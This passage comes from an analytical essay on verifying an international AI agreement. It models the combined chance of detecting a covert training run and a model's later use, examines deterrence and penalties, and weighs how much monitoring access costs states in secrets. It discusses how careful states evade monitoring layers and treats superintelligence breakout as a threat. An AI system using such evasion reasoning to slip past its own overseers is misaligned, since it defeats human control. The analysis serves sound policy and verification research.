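| Limit on internal use | A model its researchers may already be able to reach | Almost none |

The first row shows that a limit on training doesn't always provide much warning either. The same 290,000 chips that need 100 days for the largest run could complete a run on the scale of 2024's leading models in a day, if their connections were fast enough. In practice the state would also need time for experiments and failed attempts. To provide a long warning, an agreement would also have to limit large clusters or slow the links between their chips.

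Rules on use have two advantages in this case. Monitors may already know the model and so have samples of its output to compare with an attack, which they would lack for a covert model. Other states could also have trained comparable models and might retaliate with them. But the Geneva Protocol suggests that the threat of retaliation mainly protects those who can retaliate, and retaliation is little help against a single decisive attack.

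Plan A relies on a different threat. The United States and China could each destroy the other's chips if the deal collapsed, which the AI Futures Project calls mutually assured compute destruction. A critic of the project's scenario objects that it has no procedure for settling disputes short of such destruction. Governments would presumably need one often under a ban on particular uses, because they would disagree about borderline cases. A threat to destroy a country's data centres is also hard to believe if the violation is an intelligence service running a forbidden operation on a few hundred chips.

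A breakdown could be worse if states had built up a lot of computing power in the meantime. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes Tom Davidson, who warns that a race to superintelligence would then be much faster and more dangerous than if the deal had never existed. The reviewer is less sure, because researchers might have used the delay to learn how to control such systems.

If Anyone Builds It takes the strictest view, that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". If that is right, rules on use come too late for the most dangerous models, and states would have to stop one another from training them. A state could still do serious damage with a weaker model before others responded, but those states might be able to contain the damage. An agreement could both limit training, to give states more warning, and ban particular uses, to cover models whose training nobody saw.

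## How far does a second chance to detect lower the standard for monitoring training?

If an agreement covers both training and use, a violator has to escape detection twice. Let *p1* be the chance that monitors detect the training in time to respond. Let *p2* be the chance of timely detection of the exploitation, given that monitors missed the training. The violator escapes with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2), so the combined chance of detection is:

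P = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Suppose the parties want a 90 per cent chance of catching a violator. With no second chance, their monitoring of training has to achieve 90 per cent alone. If p2 is 0.6, it has to achieve only 75 per cent. Out of 100 violators, monitors would miss 25 during training and catch 15 of those later, leaving 10. If p2 is 0.1, the requirement falls only to 89 per cent, because monitors would catch just one of the 11 violators they had missed. In general:

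required p1 = 1 − (1 − P) ÷ (1 − p2)

A second chance adds most when the monitoring of training is poor. If p1 is 0.5, raising p2 by ten percentage points adds five points to the combined chance, but if p1 is 0.9, it adds only one. The second chance may therefore become more important as models need less computation to train and p1 falls. If p1 fell to 0.5, the parties would need a p2 of 0.8 to keep the combined chance at 90 per cent. But many of the advances that reduce the computation needed to train models also reduce the computation needed to run them, which lowers p2.

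Nobody has measured p1 or p2 for a covert AI model, so the values used here are only illustrations.

### The violator chooses the route

The value of p2 depends on what the state does with its model. Suppose it is 0.6 for economic production, 0.3 for AI research and 0.1 for espionage. The espionage figure is close to the 12 per cent chance of exposure in the earlier example of a state that carried out only five cyber operations.

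If the parties accept a p1 of 0.75 because they expect to notice an economic boom, a state that wants the model only for espionage has a 22.5 per cent chance of escaping detection, more than twice the 10 per cent they meant to allow. Keeping that chance at 10 per cent requires a p1 of 0.89, one percentage point lower than the 0.90 they would need without a second chance to detect the model.

Baker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole verification systems, which they treat as about as strong as their weakest part, with two exceptions. A violator may accept a higher risk if the safest route is too expensive, and it may combine several small violations that monitors would not notice separately.

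The parties could also set different targets for different uses. Governments already spy on one another, and they might tolerate somewhat better spying if they were confident of stopping a covert project from building a much stronger successor. The p2 for AI research would then matter most, and it depends heavily on how long the project takes, which can outweigh even a fivefold difference in the monthly detection rate. With a detection rate of 1 per cent a month, the other parties would have a 69 per cent chance of catching a ten-year project in time, which would lower the required p1 to 0.68. With a rate of 5 per cent a month, they would have only a 26 per cent chance of catching a nine-month project in time, and the required p1 would be about 0.865.

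### A state that escapes once is likely to escape again

If some violators are better at hiding than others, the formula overstates the combined chance of detection when p1 and p2 are each estimated from all violators.

Suppose half of violators are careless, and monitors have an 80 per cent chance of catching them at each stage. The other half are careful. Monitors have a 20 per cent chance of catching them during training and a 10 per cent chance during use. Out of 100 violators:

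| | Careless | Careful | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a covert training run | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Monitors catch during training | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Monitors catch during use | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Escape | 2 | 36 | 38 |

The average chance of detection is 50 per cent for training and 45 per cent for use. Putting those averages into the formula gives a combined chance of about 73 per cent, but monitors catch only 62 per cent of violators. The formula is correct, but 0.45 is the wrong value for p2, which has to describe the 50 violators who remain after the training stage. Of those 50, 40 are careful. Monitors catch 12 of the 50, so p2 is 0.24.

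Even 62 per cent may be optimistic, because a government that knows it is bad at keeping secrets may never try to break the rules. If 90 of the 100 violators were careful, monitors would catch only 35 per cent.

How closely the two chances are linked depends on why monitors missed the training. In 1962 American analysts missed the Soviet missiles in Cuba for a month because no aircraft had flown over them, and found them after the next suitable flight. Another look is less likely to help if the state has put its chips under a hydroelectric dam, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario. If the finished model runs on the same chips, whatever hid the training will probably hide the use too.

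The remedy is to look for different kinds of evidence. Baker and colleagues call their six layers of verification "largely independent" and point out that avoiding one method can increase exposure to another. For example, an underwater data centre would be hard to see from a satellite, but few companies know how to build one, and somebody at those companies might talk. Tampering with chips to falsify their records would similarly require engineers who could report it. This works less well against a state that relies on a few carefully vetted and closely watched people, because three of the six layers (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work) depend at least partly on somebody revealing the secret.

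### How much detection is enough to deter a state?

The 90 per cent target was arbitrary. Another way to set one is to ask what chance of detection would make cheating unattractive. Suppose a state gains *G* if it gets away with a violation and loses *L* if the other parties catch it in time and punish it. On average, cheating brings it (1 − P) × G − P × L. This is negative, so a state that cared only about the average would not cheat, if:

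P > G ÷ (G + L)

| Gain compared with loss | Combined chance needed | Required p1 if p2 is 0.1 | Required p1 if p2 is 0.3 | Required p1 if p2 is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 44% | 29% | None |
| 4 times the loss | 80% | 78% | 71% | 50% |
| 9 times | 90% | 89% | 86% | 75% |
| 99 times | 99% | 98.9% | 98.6% | 97.5% |

If the gain from cheating is no larger than the loss from being caught, a good chance of detection during use could deter cheating without any monitoring of training. If the gain is 99 times the loss, even a 0.6 chance of detection during use (p2) hardly relaxes the standard. As the gain (G) grows without limit, the required chance of detection approaches 100 per cent. A government that expected a covert superintelligence to give it permanent dominance over its rivals might see its gain as practically unlimited, and then no realistic monitoring would deter it.

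Detection would still be useful in that case, because the other parties could stop the attempts they discovered, but they would have to discover every one. If five states each made one attempt, and each attempt independently had a 90 per cent combined chance of being detected, the chance of at least one escaping detection would be 41 per cent. At 99 per cent, it would be about 5 per cent.

The size of the gain also affects which use a state chooses. Suppose p1 is 0.6 and the penalty is 10 units. Espionage is worth 5 units and has a p2 of 0.1, while AI research is worth 30 units and has a p2 of 0.3. The combined chance of detection is 64 per cent for espionage, above the 33 per cent needed to deter it. For AI research it is 72 per cent, below the 75 per cent needed. The state therefore chooses AI research, even though monitors are more likely to detect it. If the parties want to catch a fixed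 share of violators, the standard depends on the use that is hardest to detect, but if they want to deter violations, it may depend on the most tempting use instead.

Several things make deterrence harder than the condition implies:

- A state that loses its model may keep what it gained by using it, such as stolen documents or a better training method. Suppose gain and loss are equal and p1 and p2 are both 0.3, so that the combined chance of 51 per cent is just enough. If a state caught during use keeps half its gain, cheating pays again.
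- The other parties may detect a violation and do little, as they did when Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. If they punish only half the violations they detect, and gain and loss are equal, a cheating state breaks even on average although they detect every violation.
- Honest states may also suffer punishment. If an honest state has a 10 per cent chance of incurring the same penalty through a false alarm, it has less to lose by cheating. With equal gain and loss, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 50 to 55 per cent.

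A state also has to act on its own estimate of P, which may be too high or too low. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details of the verification methods, so that outsiders can test them, and keeping others secret. A potential violator would then have to worry about unknown methods.

### Can a severe penalty make up for poor detection?

If the loss is nine times the gain, a 10 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a state. MIRI's technical governance team, which proposed the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, relies partly on penalties of this kind. It expects that leaders who believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone would threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that refuses monitoring, and would be willing to do so even at the risk of war.

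Leaders who hold that belief would have little reason to build superintelligence. The threat is needed mainly to deter governments that don't share that belief, which may see an enormous gain in being first and may doubt that anyone would start a war over ambiguous evidence. Baker and colleagues list milder penalties, including sanctions, export controls and the loss of security guarantees or shared AI benefits, but most of these would also hurt the countries imposing them.

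MIRI also wants to deny a violator the means to succeed. One member of its team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under its treaty, and expects the number to fall as monitors find more chips and others wear out. Even 10,000 would be enough for the fleet of 200,000 agents, so limiting chips this way would reduce the gain from AI research more than the gain from espionage.

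### How much should an agreement rely on the second chance?

Baker and colleagues treat the visible effects of using a model as only supplementary evidence, but p2 need not be low overall, because their six layers of verification are meant to cover large-scale deployment as well as training. Inspectors who track chips or talk to staff could discover a covert model in use without noticing any change in the economy.

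A blind test could show whether this is too cautious. OpenAI and Anthropic both used unreleased models in 2026 before announcing what they had achieved. Analysts who had not followed the news could try to identify, from public evidence from the months before the announcements, which companies had such a model and since when. If they were usually right, with few false alarms, the case for relying on visible effects would be stronger. The test would still be easier than detecting a real covert model, because neither company was trying to deceive foreign intelligence services.

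The AI Futures Project accepts imperfect monitoring for a different reason: it expects covert projects to be small and slow. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise the argument behind Plan A, about 99 per cent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that states could declare, and a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. The scenario assumes 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide, so the remaining 1 per cent would still be 2 million, and the argument depends on a project of that size being slow.

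This argument would fail if a small cluster could train a dangerous system, a weakness that *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* also identifies. The evidence is mixed. MIRI cites early research suggesting that about two-thirds of recent AI innovations were developed with less computing power than 16 H100s provide, so a covert project could probably make many discoveries. But MIRI adds that many innovations have to be tested at a much larger scale to show whether they work, and a covert project would have few chips to spare for that.

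A supervised "shadow" project with about as many chips as a covert project might have could test how far such a project would get. If it kept up with much larger projects, the AI Futures Project's case for tolerating some hidden chips would be much weaker. MIRI's writer has mixed feelings about the idea. It resembles companies hiring people to test their security by breaking in, but it might also lead the good guys to "chase a ghost off of a cliff" by building what they fear.

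Nuclear experts have long debated whether to judge monitoring by the worst violation anyone can imagine. Panda and his co-author James McKeon argue that good verification should help governments avoid worst-case thinking, although they accept that governments can't ignore the worst case when the stakes are high. Without good verification, a government that knows little about a rival's abilities may spend heavily preparing for threats that don't exist. By this reasoning, an agreement with a combined 70 per cent chance of detection could be worth having if the alternative was an unrestricted race in which both sides assumed the worst.

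Panda and McKeon also warn AI researchers against confusing two kinds of nuclear verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's civilian nuclear programmes remain civilian. Arms control treaties let states check one another's compliance with agreed limits, through methods ranging from intrusive inspections to remote sensors.

Neither kind requires monitors to catch every violation. The agency aims for timely detection of the diversion of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. Paul Nitze, an adviser to Ronald Reagan, applied a similar standard to the INF Treaty in 1988. He considered verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to keep the Soviet Union from benefiting.

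An AI agreement could likewise specify the smallest hidden cluster that monitors must be able to find, and how quickly they must find it. A cluster of a few hundred chips might not count as significant if the parties were mainly worried about AI research, but it would have to if they wanted to prevent espionage or a surprise cyber attack.

The strongest reason to reject this approach would be evidence that one small, undetected project could gain an irreversible advantage. *If Anyone Builds It* already makes this claim about superintelligence, which is why it opposes allowing even one breakout. If the claim is right, an agreement's safety depends only on the worst case, and the average chance of detection is a poor guide to it.

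### What greater certainty costs in secrets

The calculations so far have assumed that the parties can raise p1 if they try hard enough, but in practice they may refuse the necessary access. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is so rare because of a problem with monitoring. States need to see enough to know whether a rival is complying, but the same access may reveal weaknesses that they could exploit in a war. The problem is worst when states can't monitor from outside and the permitted and forbidden activities take place in the same buildings.

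Data centres fit that description fairly well. According to Daley, a monitor checking a training run could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. Better analysis increases this risk, because AI that can detect a forbidden run in the records can also extract secrets from them. A state that fears this will supply less data. Its rivals will then be less certain that it is complying, and opponents of the agreement in those countries will demand more access.

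Suppose the parties refuse any monitoring intrusive enough to raise p1 above 0.8. They would then need a p2 of 0.5 to reach a 90 per cent overall chance of detection. With a p2 of 0.1, they could reach at most 82 per cent, and they would have to decide whether that was good enough.

Daley argues that such decisions are political. In early 1963, when seismologists couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory and Washington asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, partly because the two sides had not agreed on how to verify a ban on them. Exploding a bomb in a large cavern would also muffle its signal. Opponents of a wider ban could point to this, but they tended to assume that the rest of the deception would go well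 for the cheater.

A second chance to detect could make such a bargain easier if the evidence came from outside the rival's facilities. Satellites, public records and intelligence work require no extra access, so a state could accept a lower p1 and give away fewer secrets. But outside evidence is weakest for espionage and military planning, and detecting those uses in a declared data centre would raise the same fears about access as monitoring training does.

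As a remedy, Daley proposes what he calls filterability, which means that monitoring equipment should separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile government. A successful demonstration would weaken Daley's case that more certainty has to expose more secrets. It would have to include attempts to piece together secrets by combining many harmless-looking answers with satellite images, hiring records and other outside information.

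States could begin that work before they agree on any limits. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI is moving too fast for that timetable and proposes short rounds of tests that measure what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Shih and colleagues also call for further research and testing, and discuss how China and the United States could develop methods that both would trust. If the testers tried to run a covert model as well as train one, governments could use some measured values in the formula.
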